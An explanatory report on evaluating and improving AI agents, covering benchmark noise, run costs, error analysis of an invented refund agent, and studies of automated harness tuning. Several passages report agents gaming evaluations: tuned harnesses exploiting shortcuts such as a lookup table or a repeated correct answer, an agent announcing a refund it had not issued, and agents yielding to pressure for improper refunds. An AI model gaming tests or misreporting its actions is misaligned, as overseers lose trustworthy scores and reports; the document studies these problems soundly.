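Some variation comes from the equipment that runs the test. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), Anthropic ran the same model and agent harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. The strictest setting stopped any task that exceeded the recommended amount, even for a moment, and the loosest had no cap.

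The success rate was 6 points higher without a resource cap than under the strictest limit. Failures caused by the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks, but this explains only part of the difference. Raising the limit to about three times the recommended resources reduced crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, looser limits made the test easier, because the agent could succeed with methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages.

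The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic has also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it has not measured this. It recommends being skeptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the test setups are known to match.

The model may change without notice. While building a leaderboard covering nine benchmarks, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that some providers swap the model behind an unchanged name. Services that route requests to several providers may also supply differently compressed copies of a model under one name.

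Repeating the trials will not fix this kind of error. If the old version ran last week on a larger machine, a hundred more trials of the new version will make the measured difference more precise, but it will still include the effect of the machine. The team should rerun both versions on the same machines over the same period, alternating between them. It should also record the model version, prompts, tool definitions, resource limits and grader version with every score. Anthropic also suggests spreading runs over several days.

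### What the runs cost

Repeated trials of long tasks get expensive. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected prices from a public leaderboard in June 2026. One pass through SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks cost $715–935, depending on the model, and one through a version with images cost up to $2,270. Kapoor and colleagues paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each.

At $1.50 a run, five trials of each of 50 tasks would cost $375 per version. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% with separate samples would cost about $4,400 for both versions combined. A refund conversation is much shorter than a programming job and should cost less.

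How the agent uses the model can change the cost of each trial, so it is worth checking before cutting the number of trials. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that the same job cost $0.08 a run with one harness and $1.86 with another, using the same model. Most of the difference came from the prompt cache, which lets a provider charge less for text it has recently processed.

EarlyEval, published in September 2026, saves money by stopping runs whose result already seems clear. It works as follows:

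1. Collect finished runs of other agents on the same tasks, with their results.
2. Train two small statistical models on the unfinished stages of those runs. One predicts success and the other failure. They use signs such as repeated actions, error messages, when the agent first edited a file, and how far its work overlaps with the reference solution, if there is one.
3. After each step of a new run, calculate both predictions.
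4. If either passes a set confidence threshold, stop the run and record the predicted result. Otherwise, let the agent continue.

Shi and colleagues tested it on more than 21,000 recorded runs from three benchmarks, each time predicting the results of an agent left out of the training data. On SWE-bench Verified, with a 95% threshold, it stopped about 35% of runs early and predicted the result correctly in about 95% of those. This saved 26% of the steps, 33% of the input tokens and 29% of the output tokens. Its estimates of the agents' success rates were off by 1.1 points on average, and its ranking of the 16 agents correlated at 0.991 with the ranking from full runs. Lowering the threshold to 75% saved 63% of the steps, but the average error rose to 4.1 points.

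The correlation is less reassuring for a team developing one agent. All 16 agents used the same harness and differed only in their model, whereas a developer mostly changes the harness, for example by rewriting a prompt or adding a tool. Shi and colleagues tested this harder case on TerminalBench by removing all runs with the same harness from the training data. Success predictions were right 69% of the time, down from 83% when they removed only runs with the same model. The savings fell from 25% of steps to 18%, at thresholds chosen to keep the average error near two points. Shi and colleagues suggest that the harness sets the rhythm of a run, which the predictions depend on.

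A change in the agent's behavior could cause a similar problem. Suppose earlier versions of an agent always failed after the same error appeared three times, but a new version has learned to recover. The predictor may stop the new version before it recovers and record a failure, hiding the improvement. Stopping early also misses damage later in the run, such as a second refund issued after a correct first one.

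EarlyEval would be of little use for the refund agent, because a new private suite has no finished runs to learn from and the agent's runs are short. Shi and colleagues left runs of fewer than ten steps out of the training data because they contain too little information. EarlyEval makes more sense for a team that repeatedly runs long tasks. That team could let a random tenth of its runs continue to the end regardless of the prediction, and retrain the predictor if its accuracy drops. Shi and colleagues recommend full runs for any score a team intends to publish.

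### What to run, and when

Not every change justifies a full test. A reasonable schedule for the refund agent would be:

| When | What to run | Trials per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On every change | About 30 tasks that the agent should nearly always pass, graded by code | One, plus three more for any task that fails |
| Every night | The whole suite, with the current version and the last release | Three to five |
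| Before a release | The whole suite and some tasks kept out of development, with every run completed | Five or more, spread over several days |

The extra trials on every change reduce false alarms. If the agent passes each of 30 tasks 98% of the time, a rule that blocks a change after any failure would block 45% of harmless changes. If the team blocks a change only when a failed task fails again in at least one of three more trials, that drops to about 4%. A change that breaks a task completely will still be blocked. A change that only makes a task unreliable may get through, and the nightly run is meant to catch it.

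The nightly run should also test the last release, because machines and providers add noise to the scores. If both versions get worse on the same night, the cause is probably the provider or the test environment. Jarmak considers three repeats a workable minimum, though they give only a rough idea of the variation.

Before the release run, the team should write down the smallest loss that would stop the release and the smallest gain that would justify the change, as Jarmak advises. It can then work out whether the suite can detect differences that small. If it can't, a result of "no significant difference" doesn't mean the versions are equally good. A team that has tried ten prompts and kept the best should expect part of that prompt's lead to be luck.

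Some failures should block a release even if they happen only once. If the agent refunds a stranger's order in one trial of 150, three successful repeats are no reason to ignore it. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, so it is easier to make the refund tool reject such refunds.

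## Finding out why runs fail

Suppose the refund agent fails 40 of the 200 trials in a nightly run. Its 80% success rate helps the team decide whether to release this version, but they can't tell from it whether to change the prompt, a tool or the model.

Intermediate measures can help explain why runs fail. *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, part of the *AI Evals* guide, recommends first checking only whether the agent met the user's goal. Once the team knows which jobs fail most often, it can check individual steps, such as whether the agent chose the right tool, filled in the arguments correctly and handled error messages. Step scores make poor targets, but a misleading score does less harm in diagnosis, where it may only send a developer looking in the wrong place.

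The end-to-end score is still the measure of whether the agent works. Microsoft gives the example of a customer who wants to return one item from an order and get faster shipping for another. Separate agents check the return policy, the stock and the shipping price, and all of them score well on their own metrics. But the final reply to the customer is wrong, because the refund amount doesn't account for the cost of the faster shipping.

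### Error analysis

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, call error analysis the most important activity in evals. Their procedure is:

1. **Collect transcripts** that represent what users do. A team without users can generate requests and run the agent on them.
2. **Write free notes** on each transcript, preferably by someone who knows the job well. At first, note only the first thing that went wrong, because later errors often follow from it.
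3. **Group similar notes** into kinds of failure.
4. **Count** the failures of each kind.
5. **Continue** until new transcripts stop adding kinds of failure or changing the existing ones.

In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) recommend a pool of at least 100 varied transcripts. A person should annotate the first 30 without a model's suggestions, which could bias their judgment. A model can then search the rest for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each one.

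The reviewer's notes should describe the problem and leave its cause for later. They should also include problems that aren't the model's fault. If the agent tells a customer that her order has shipped but has no way to look up a tracking link, *AI Evals* would have the reviewer write that down.

Failed trials are the obvious place to start. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also suggests reading tasks with mixed results across trials, runs that nearly reached the step limit, and successes with suspiciously few steps, which may be shortcuts. Keyword searches can quickly find more cases, but they are unreliable for counting them. When Dubois, Zorer and colleagues searched for refusals using words such as "sorry" and "not able", they missed some because models refuse in many ways.

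### Forty failed refunds

The counts below are invented. They show what a team might find after reading all 40 failed trials of the refund agent.

| First thing that went wrong | Last step that went right | Trials | Likely fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The postcode tool rejected a correct postcode typed without a space | Asking for the postcode | 14 | Make the tool ignore spaces |
| The agent counted the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date | Finding the order | 9 | Label both dates in the lookup results |
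| The agent picked the wrong order | Checking the postcode | 6 | Have the agent ask when several orders fit |
| The refund left out shipping | Deciding that a refund was due | 4 | Include shipping in the total that the lookup returns |
| The simulated customer left early | Varied | 3 | Rerun the trial |
| The agent announced a refund it had not issued | Deciding that a refund was due | 2 | Unclear, so read more transcripts |
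| The grader rejected a valid refusal | The whole job | 2 | Correct the grader |

Going by the counts, the postcode tool is the first thing to fix, and a programmer could do it in minutes. Grouping the failures by how they ended would have hidden this. The agent wrongly refused a refund in 23 trials, 14 times because of the postcode tool and nine times because of the dates. A developer who saw only "23 wrongful refusals" might tell the agent to be more generous. This would fix neither cause, and the agent might start paying customers who had failed the postcode check.

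Fixing the tool can raise the success rate from 80% to at most 87%, and to less if some of the 14 trials then fail for another reason. The difference between 14 and nine could easily be chance, but both fixes take little work, so the team can make both without knowing which problem is more common. The team should also check how many different tasks the 14 trials came from. If they are repeated trials of three tasks, the tool may be a much smaller problem for real customers. The counts also don't measure cost, and a refund on the wrong order may cost more than several wrongful refusals.

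The second column is a simplified version of what *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?* calls a transition failure matrix. The full matrix has a row for each possible last successful step and a column for each possible first failure. The full version is more useful when an agent's steps can come in many different orders.

Before blaming a behavior for the failures, the team should check how often it occurs in successful trials. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison the first step in linking a behavior to results. Suppose the tool also rejected a correct postcode in two of the 160 successful trials, where the customer happened to retype it with a space. Then 14 of the 16 trials with a rejection failed (88%), compared with 26 of the other 184 (14%). Now suppose the agent looked up the purchases twice in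 30 of the 40 failures and 120 of the 160 successes. That behavior is equally common in both groups, at 75%, so it is probably harmless.

### Can a model find the error?

Automated tools are still poor at finding the step where a run went wrong. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) tested a plain model judge, using GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, on a collection of failed runs. The judge identified both the failing step and the kind of failure only 2–4% of the time. AgentScope, a more structured method, raised this to 28–31%. AgentScope got the kind of failure right, whether or not it found the step, in 42–46% of cases, compared with 18–21% for the plain judge.

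*FALAT* (2026) traces which steps depend on which to find the decisive error, the one whose correction would have made the run succeed. It identified the step containing that error in 46.0% of algorithm-generated runs and 29.1% of harder, hand-crafted ones.

Requiring the exact step is strict, since a developer who starts reading one step away will probably still find the error. Mislabeling the kind of failure matters more, because if more than half of the labels are wrong, a table of counts like the one above could lead a team to the wrong fix. Newer models may do better, but a model's labels should be compared with the team's own before the team relies on them.

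Searching for a failure that a person has already described should be easier. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model can be good at recognizing a specific behavior in a transcript even if it is an unreliable agent. But a search for known failures won't find new ones, so *AI Evals* recommends including some random transcripts in every batch.

### Failures before and after the key point

An agent can fail a test of an ability before it gets to use that ability. If the postcode tool rejects a customer, the agent never sees the delivery date, so the failed trial doesn't show whether the agent can apply the 30-day limit.

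*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases using checkpoints. It defines *exposure* as reaching the earliest checkpoint at which the agent has what it needs to use the ability under test. A run counts as reaching exposure only if the evidence the agent needs appears in the transcript, for example in a tool's output. Trying to get it is not enough. The paper then reports the overall success rate, the share of runs that reached exposure, and the success rate among those runs.

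In one of their tests, an agent had to observe a piece of information, carry out other steps, and then use the information. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 10 of 15 runs, and in nine of those it had never observed the information. It succeeded in 5 of the 6 runs where it did observe it, so poor memory can explain at most one of the failures.

Transcripts suggested what was stopping it, and Shao and colleagues tested this explanation with an experiment:

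1. They prepared a hint that addressed the suspected obstacle without giving away the information the agent had to find.
2. They wrote a placebo, a message of the same length with no useful content.
3. They ran the same 92 versions of the task with the hint, with the placebo and with no message, and inserted each message at the same point in the run.
4. They paired the hint and placebo runs of each version and compared them using McNemar's test.

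A later repeat of the experiment used the same messages with a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. A few runs crashed for technical reasons, which left 87 and 91 complete pairs.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reached the key state with the placebo | 57 of 87 (65.5%) | 90 of 91 (98.9%) |
| Reached the key state with the hint | 83 of 87 (95.4%) | 72 of 91 (79.1%) |
| Completed the task with the placebo | 56 of 87 (64.4%) | 40 of 91 (44.0%) |
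| Completed the task with the hint | 82 of 87 (94.3%) | 28 of 91 (30.8%) |
| Completed the task after reaching the key state, all conditions | 205 of 210 (97.6%) | 90 of 249 (36.1%) |

For the older model, the hint made the difference in 29 pairs and the placebo in 3, which is very strong evidence that the suspected obstacle was real. The hint also brought many more runs to the key state, and 86 of the 88 hinted runs that got there completed the task. This suggests that the runs that reached the key state unaided did not have a high success rate only because they were the easy ones.

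The placebo matters because any extra message can change what an agent does. The older model reached the key state in about 73% of runs with no message and 65% with the placebo. Comparing the hint with no message would therefore have made the hint's effect look smaller.

The newer model almost always reached the key state without help, and the hint made it less likely to do so. Most of its failures came later, and Shao and colleagues did not determine why. Its completion rate was lower with the hint, which could be chance (p = 0.08), but a team that kept the hint after switching models would at best have gained nothing from it. The experiment shows that a diagnosis can stop being valid when the model changes, which is a good reason to repeat error analysis after a switch. It covers one kind of task and two models from one company, so it can't show how often this happens.

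The refund agent's broken postcode tool just needs to be repaired. The method is more useful for the date errors, because their cause is less certain. The hint could say that order records contain both an order date and a delivery date, and the placebo could be an equally long message about the shop's opening hours. If the hint doesn't reduce the date errors, relabeling the dates probably won't either.

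### Similar scores on the web, different failures

For *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten websites that record every meaningful step an agent takes, such as opening an item's page or applying a filter. Each of their 1,800 tasks has exactly one correct item. Many also include decoys that look right in the search results and can be ruled out only by opening their pages.

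Three small agents had similar success rates but different strengths. An agent counted as having found the right item if the last item page it opened before its final action was the correct one.

| Agent | Completed the task (%) | Found the right item (%) | Completed the task after finding it (%) | Average clicks and other actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fara-7B | 35.7 | 47.3 | 75.0 | 18.9 |
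| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4 | 43.3 | 78.6 | 28.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1 | 49.2 | 73.9 | 35.0 |

UI-TARS was best at finding the item and worst at finishing the task, while GUI-Owl was the reverse. Fara took far fewer actions than the others and reached the least of the relevant information, so it may have stopped searching too early.

Chung and colleagues emphasize these differences, but the similarities are at least as useful to a developer. All three agents failed to find the right item in more than half of the tasks, and found it but then failed in only about 9–13%. A team using any of the three should first work on getting the agent to find the right item.

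Chung and colleagues located individual errors by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task and looking for the last state they shared. For most agents, the most common first mistake was opening the wrong item's page. Agents also failed by acting too soon, usually before they had examined the items closely or explored the site enough.

A team that runs every task five times can make the same comparison by hand. If the refund agent passes a task three times and fails it twice, the point where the passing and failing transcripts diverge is a good place to start reading.

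Chung and colleagues also compared agents' skills by checking whether each run included the kinds of action found in a shortest solution. Like similar measures, this one relies on a single path, although an agent might reasonably use search where that solution uses filters. The simulated sites are tidier than real ones.

### Reading transcripts before trusting a score

Error analysis sometimes shows that the score is wrong. Anthropic doesn't take an eval score at face value until someone has looked into the eval's details and read some transcripts. Its standard is that failures should seem fair, meaning a reader can see what the agent got wrong and why. Five of the 40 failures in the invented refund counts don't meet this standard, because the simulated customer or the grader was at fault.

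Kirgis and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody can credibly evaluate an agent without analyzing its logs, which include its instructions and the grader's decisions as well as the transcript. People who rely on a benchmark score assume that it reflects what the agent can do, that this ability will carry over to real use, and that the agent will be safe to deploy. A pass or fail can't confirm any of these. The agent may have found the answer online, failed because a tool was missing, or succeeded after a dangerous step.

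One study tested 13 agents on the airline tasks of τ-bench. Model judges read the logs alongside the expected answers, and people checked the judges' results. This review found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had expected answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading. Excluding these tasks raised the agents' average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%.

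Removing hard tasks always raises a score, so the increase alone doesn't prove that the tasks were faulty. The two averages imply a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the excluded tasks, which could mean that they were broken or just very hard. The evidence that they were broken is therefore the specific faults that the reviewers found.

The logs also showed a weakness that was not visible in the score. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to give an improper refund, credit or upgrade roughly four times as often. A database check can detect an improper refund, but finding out that the agent gave in to pressure requires reading the conversation.

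Kirgis and colleagues answer three objections:

- **Better benchmarks would make log analysis unnecessary.** They reply that designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find.
- **Only results matter.** They reply that a test is supposed to predict future behavior, and a lucky shortcut may not work again.
- **Model judges will make mistakes when reading logs too, and reading long logs is expensive.** They reply that even imperfect log analysis is informative, and that reading a few logs closely tells an evaluator more than extra runs would.

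The last reply is the weakest. It includes no cost comparison, and whether reading transcripts is better than running more trials depends on the question. Running more trials is the right way to find out whether a five-point gain is luck, but it can't reveal a broken grader, because the grader will make the same mistake every time.

An apparent improvement deserves the same scrutiny as a failure. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts a case from a talk by Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic. A newer model scored nine points higher than its predecessor on a data analysis test. Buleandra read the transcripts before reporting the gain to Anthropic's researchers. He found that the newer model usually limited the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After he repaired the defect, much of the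 gain disappeared.

Arize sells evaluation tools and doesn't say how much of the gain remained, so the case is more an illustration than a measurement. Statistical analysis would not have revealed the problem, because the newer model really did score higher on that test. When a score moves, Arize suggests asking which cases changed, where the old and new transcripts diverge, whether the grader treated both versions alike, and whether anything besides the agent changed.

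### When a component needs its own test

A component is worth testing separately if full runs often fail there, the team expects to change it several times, and it has a right answer that doesn't depend on the rest of the run. For the postcode tool, an ordinary software test with ten ways of typing a postcode is enough. For an agent that searches documents, *AI Evals* recommends first checking how many of the relevant documents the search finds, then testing how well the agent uses them.

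Before building a test, it helps to reproduce the failure in its simplest form. A developer could tell the model that an order was placed on 14 May and arrived on 20 May, and ask whether a customer who reports damage on 15 June is within 30 days of delivery. The answer is yes, because 26 days have passed since delivery, although 32 have passed since the order. If the model gets this wrong, the team can work on the error without running whole conversations. If the model answers correctly, the problem probably comes from the lookup results or the rest of the conversation. The developer can then replay a real conversation up to the decision and test only what the agent does next.

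Panaversity's *Component vs end to end evals*, a lesson based on AI researcher Andrew Ng's teaching, puts component tests between two end-to-end tests. The team uses error analysis to find the weak component, improves it using a test of that component alone, and then reruns the whole agent to confirm the gain.

The overall score may not be enough for that confirmation. The date errors caused nine failures in 200 trials, so fixing them all would raise the success rate by at most 4.5 points, too little to detect reliably with 200 trials. The team should also count the date errors in the new transcripts. A fall from nine to one is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02, treating the trials as independent), even if the overall score has barely moved.

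Several signs suggest that a component test has become a target:

- Its score keeps rising, but full runs fail at that step as often as before.
- The agent passes nearly every case in the test, while new transcripts still contain the failure it was meant to catch.
- The agent has picked up a habit that helps only in the test, such as reciting both dates to every customer.
- The team approves releases because the component score went up, without checking whether more customers got the right refund.

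When every component scores well but end-to-end results are poor, the problem may also be the choice of steps. *Improve agentic performance with evals and error analysis part 2* suggests that such a workflow may be too rigid, and describes teams removing fixed steps as models improve. If so, the team may need to drop a step and its test.

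## Improving the agent against its evals without overfitting

Dropping a step, repairing a tool or rewording a prompt can break something that used to work. A team can catch this damage by improving the agent in a short, repeated cycle:

1. Pick one group of failures from the error analysis.
2. Add a few tasks that reproduce it, with at least one where the obvious fix would give the wrong result.
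3. Change one thing in the prompt, a tool or another part of the agent harness.
4. Run the old and new versions on the same tasks.
5. Compare the results task by task, and read the transcripts of any task that got worse.
6. Check the *regression eval*, a set of tasks that the agent should nearly always pass.
7. Keep the change or revert it.

### Two cycles with the refund agent

The numbers in this example are invented. The regression eval has 30 tasks, and the team runs every task five times.

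The first cycle deals with the largest group of failures, in which the tool rejected correct postcodes because they had no space. Four existing tasks contain this failure. The team adds a task where the customer also types the postcode in lower case, and another where the postcode is wrong and the agent must not pay. A programmer then makes the tool ignore spaces and letter case.

In the second cycle, the team tries to fix the agent's mistake of counting the 30 days from the order date. Two existing tasks and four new ones test for this mistake. The team first adds a line to the prompt: "Count the 30 days from delivery, and give the customer the benefit of the doubt."

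| | Postcodes | Dates, first try | Dates, second try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change | Tool ignores spaces and capitals | New line in the prompt | Lookup results label both dates |
| Trials passed on the six targeted tasks | 11 → 28 of 30 | 4 → 27 of 30 | 4 → 26 of 30 |
| Trials passed on the regression eval | 149 → 148 of 150 | 148 → 133 of 150 | 148 → 149 of 150 |
| Decision | Keep | Revert | Keep |

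The prompt line fixed most of the date errors, but in three refusal tasks the agent began to pay customers who had reported the damage too late. The agent passed 23 more targeted trials and 15 fewer regression trials, so its overall success rate went up. A team that looked only at that rate would have kept the change. The line contained two instructions rather than one, and the transcripts showed that the second had caused these wrong payments. The team removed the line and labeled the dates instead.

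Mullen and Gunderman see protection against regressions as the main purpose of an eval suite. They care less about confirming a 2% gain than about knowing that a new prompt, tool or model hasn't made the agent worse overall.

### Capability evals, regression evals and saturation

A *capability eval* is a set of tasks that the agent mostly fails at first, and the team uses it to measure improvement. Anthropic recommends moving these tasks to the regression eval once the agent passes nearly all of them. The postcode tasks could move after a few more good runs. The agent still fails the date tasks too often, so they would set off constant false alarms in a regression eval.

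A capability eval is *saturated* when the agent passes every task that has a solution. Progress looks slow even before that, because only the hardest tasks are left. Suppose the refund agent passes 38 of 40 tasks and one of the other two is broken. Even a perfect agent would then score only 2.5 points higher.

A suite can also fail to show that a new model is better because it has the wrong kind of tasks. Anthropic, which makes Opus 4.5, reports that the code-review company Qodo was unimpressed by the model at first, because Qodo tested coding in a single attempt and the model had improved mostly on longer, more complex work. Qodo then built a new eval for agents, which gave it a clearer picture. Anthropic presents this as a case of saturation, but the tasks seem to have been too short as much as too easy. The refund agent's suite has the same weakness if every task concerns a single damaged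 order, since it can't show whether a new model copes better with a customer who has three orders and a missing parcel.

Teams often have to change models. OpenAI, for example, gave six months' notice that it would withdraw GPT-5 from its API on 11 December 2026. Anthropic says that a team with evals can adopt a new model in days, while a team without them faces weeks of testing. Anthropic gives no measurements, but the claim is plausible because a team with evals has already done most of the work. It runs both evals on the new model, reads the new failures, adjusts the prompt and reruns the evals. Adjusting the prompt makes the comparison fairer, because the team wrote the existing prompt around the old model's mistakes.

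### The best of twenty versions

An agent *overfits* when its score rises on the tasks used in development but not on other tasks of the same kind. Choosing the version with the highest score can inflate that score, even if nobody tailors the agent to the tasks.

Suppose a team writes 20 versions of a prompt, each with a true pass rate of 60%, and tries each version once on 30 tasks. If all the results are independent, the best version will typically pass 23 tasks, or 77%, by luck alone. The best of five versions would typically score 70%, and the best of 100 would typically score 80%. More tasks reduce the effect of luck. On 150 tasks, the best of 20 versions would typically score only about 67%. The effect is also smaller if the agent always passes or always fails many of the tasks, because luck only matters on the others.

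The easiest remedy is to run the winner again, alongside the old version. In this example, its score would probably fall back to around 60%. A second run on the same tasks won't show whether the prompt fits those tasks too closely. To check for that, the team needs a *held-out set*, a group of tasks that it keeps out of development and uses only to check whether gains are real. The team should use this set rarely. If it scores all 20 versions on the held-out set and picks the best, it repeats the original mistake with different tasks.

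Even an untouched held-out set can share the quirks of the development tasks. If ORD-102 is the damaged order in every task, a prompt that tells the agent to start with ORD-102 will do well on both sets. New tasks based on recent customer requests are the best protection, because nobody designed them alongside the old ones. Related tasks, such as the matched pair in which one refund is due and the other should be refused, should go in the same set.

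### Coding agents that change the agent

A coding agent can now run most of the cycle, which makes it easy to try a hundred versions instead of five. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) provides a working example, an agent that answers questions about a fictional company for a possible buyer. The loop has six steps:

1. Run the agent and record the transcripts.
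2. Collect comments on them from an expert and from a model.
3. Have a model turn the transcripts and comments into evals for Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool.
4. Run the evals.
5. Use HALO, a tool that looks for recurring failures in transcripts, to rank possible changes to the harness.
6. Pass the ranked list to Codex, which makes the changes.

OpenAI suggests having a developer approve each change at first and automating more as the team comes to trust the evals. It also says to check generated evals before adding them to a permanent suite.

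In the example, the agent passed all five generated evals, but this is weak evidence because the evals graded the same recorded answers that the model had used to write them. In one eval, the agent is supposed to rely on the finance department's figure of $36.9 million for annual recurring revenue. But in the file that supplies this figure, the opening revenue plus the year's gains minus its losses is only $29.1 million. An agent that noticed the discrepancy and refused to rely on the figure would probably fail the eval.

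Mullen and Gunderman describe a simpler loop, in which a model edits its own prompt until a failing test passes, while the other tests check that the edits break nothing else. If the loop stops at the first pass, it can keep a useless edit. An agent that passes a task 20% of the time whatever its prompt has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Mullen and Gunderman advise against blocking a change because of one noisy run and prefer to track pass rates over batches of runs. A loop should likewise require several passes before it stops.

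*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) borrows stricter rules from software releases. Each round produces only one candidate version. A model that can't see the agent's prompt or code describes the failures, and scripts count them. A coding agent then writes the candidate, which runs on the same development tasks as the current version. Whether the candidate is accepted depends on how many tasks changed from fail to pass (fixes) and from pass to fail (regressions), and on whether the fixes match the candidate's stated purpose. Held-out tasks are used only once, at the end.

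In one round on StableToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks, the candidate fixed 42 tasks and broke 28. AgentDevel rejected it despite the net gain of 14. The next candidate fixed 25 and broke 3, and AgentDevel accepted it. Zhang sets no universal threshold, but a rule from a different study, by Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, would have made the same decision in all 11 rounds. It keeps a change only if

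fixes − 2 × regressions > 0

The rule would also have rejected the refund agent's prompt line, if only just, since that line fixed six tasks and broke three.

AgentDevel roughly doubled the agent's score on three benchmarks, from 11% to 22% on SWE-bench Lite, 15% to 30% on SWE-bench Verified and 17% to 35.5% on WebArena. On StableToolBench, the score rose from 54% to 73.5%. But the starting agents were weak. They all used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which passed the tests on about two thirds of the SWE-bench Verified problems in METR's study of maintainers, compared with the starting agent's 15% on that benchmark.

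Zhang also ran the WebArena experiment without the release rule. Regressions on the development tasks rose from 18 to 95, but the held-out score was similar, at 35.0% without the rule and 34.2% with it. The rule therefore protected tasks that already worked, but there is no sign that it reduced overfitting. With the rule, the final agent passed 78.5% of the development tasks and 34.2% of the held-out ones. If it started at about 17% on both, little more than a quarter of its gain on the development tasks carried over to the held-out ones.

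### How much of an automated gain carries over

Several studies from the second half of 2026 measured this directly. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, tested three methods in which a model repeatedly rewrites the harness around another model. They divided each gain into three parts, using the scores of four versions of the harness:

- overfitting = tuned − tuned with its shortcuts disabled
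- extra computing = original with the tuned version's computing budget − original
- remainder = tuned with its shortcuts disabled − original with that budget

In the 21 settings with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computing for 14%. An AI agent looked for the shortcuts, and people checked its proposals. The agent may have missed some shortcuts, so the remaining 32% is an upper limit on real improvement.

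The most extreme shortcut appeared in ALFWorld, the set of simulated household tasks, where the tuned harness for a very small model solved every development task without calling the model. The harness had become a 503-line program with a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found. On a mathematics benchmark, different tuning methods discovered that the same answer choice was repeatedly correct.

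The 54% depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, because 13 of the 21 settings used ALFWorld or the mathematics test. In the five SWE-bench settings, overfitting averaged only about 5% of the gain. But in two of those five, the tuned harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks, even though the method had found no overfitting in either. So a held-out test is still necessary after an audit for shortcuts.

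Piao and colleagues studied a narrower kind of tuning, in which a model rewrites a *skill*, a set of instructions or code that the agent loads before each task. Of 21 skills that improved results on training tasks, 5 kept the whole gain on new tasks of the same type, 13 kept part of it, and 3 kept none.

Skills that generalized poorly often turned a fix for one task into a rule for all tasks. In one case, the original instruction was to create a summary file when the task required one, and an edit changed it to always create one. The training score rose by 5 points and the test score fell by 5. Another edit from the same run added general checks on files and data. It raised the training score by only 2.5 points but the test score by 10.

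A model judge that read the finished skills ranked 86% of pairs in the same order as the test results, but it was poor at predicting the effect of a single edit. It predicted that both of these edits would do harm. Changes therefore still need to be tested by running them.

A third study found no consistent gain on held-out tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) retested a method from *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), which had tuned its harness on all 89 tasks in the previous version of Terminal-Bench. They split Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for tuning the harness, 10 for choosing a version of it and 34 for the final test. On those 34 tasks, the scores of three models changed by +1.2, 0.0 and −1.4 points.

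Wang and colleagues interpret this as severe overfitting, but their results are better evidence that the method did little on this benchmark than that its gains disappeared. Even when they tuned and tested on the same tasks, the average success rate on a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. With 34 tasks, they could also have missed a modest improvement. Using the same amount of compute to make five attempts, then using the tests to pick one that worked, raised the success rate to 82.0%, although a live agent rarely has tests that can identify a correct answer.

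In other studies, the gains from tuning carried over to at least some new tasks. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) tuned a coding agent on one benchmark, and the agent gained 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual without further tuning. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tuned a research agent on only three tasks and found the largest gain on those three, a smaller one on similar tasks, and no clear gain on unrelated ones. A shop that tunes its agent on refunds should likewise expect a smaller gain, or none, when the agent starts handling exchanges.

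Tuning also seems to help mostly with tasks that the agent can already do occasionally. In *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), an agent solved 53 tasks at least once in 64 attempts each before tuning. The tuned version solved 49 of those and 7 others. Its success rate on a single attempt rose by 25 points, and 21 of those points came from the 49 tasks it could already solve. If the refund agent passes a task in one trial of five, a better prompt may be enough. If it has never passed in dozens of trials and the task is sound, a new tool or model is more likely to help.

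### Why automated loops need better graders

A developer who changes a prompt by hand usually reads a few transcripts and may notice that the agent is passing for the wrong reason. An automated loop keeps whatever scores well, so the more versions it tries, the more likely it is to keep one that passes because of a fault in the grader. OpenAI's *Build iterative repair loops with Codex* (2026) therefore limits such loops to work that "can be measured with trustworthy feedback".

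*Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company keeps people involved in improving an agent that drafts US tax returns. Accountants correct the drafts before filing, and the software compares each draft with the filed return and groups similar differences. After review, recurring errors become evals. Codex then looks for the cause, makes a change, and runs both the new eval and a broader regression suite. Engineers decide whether to release the change, and unclear cases go back to the product team.

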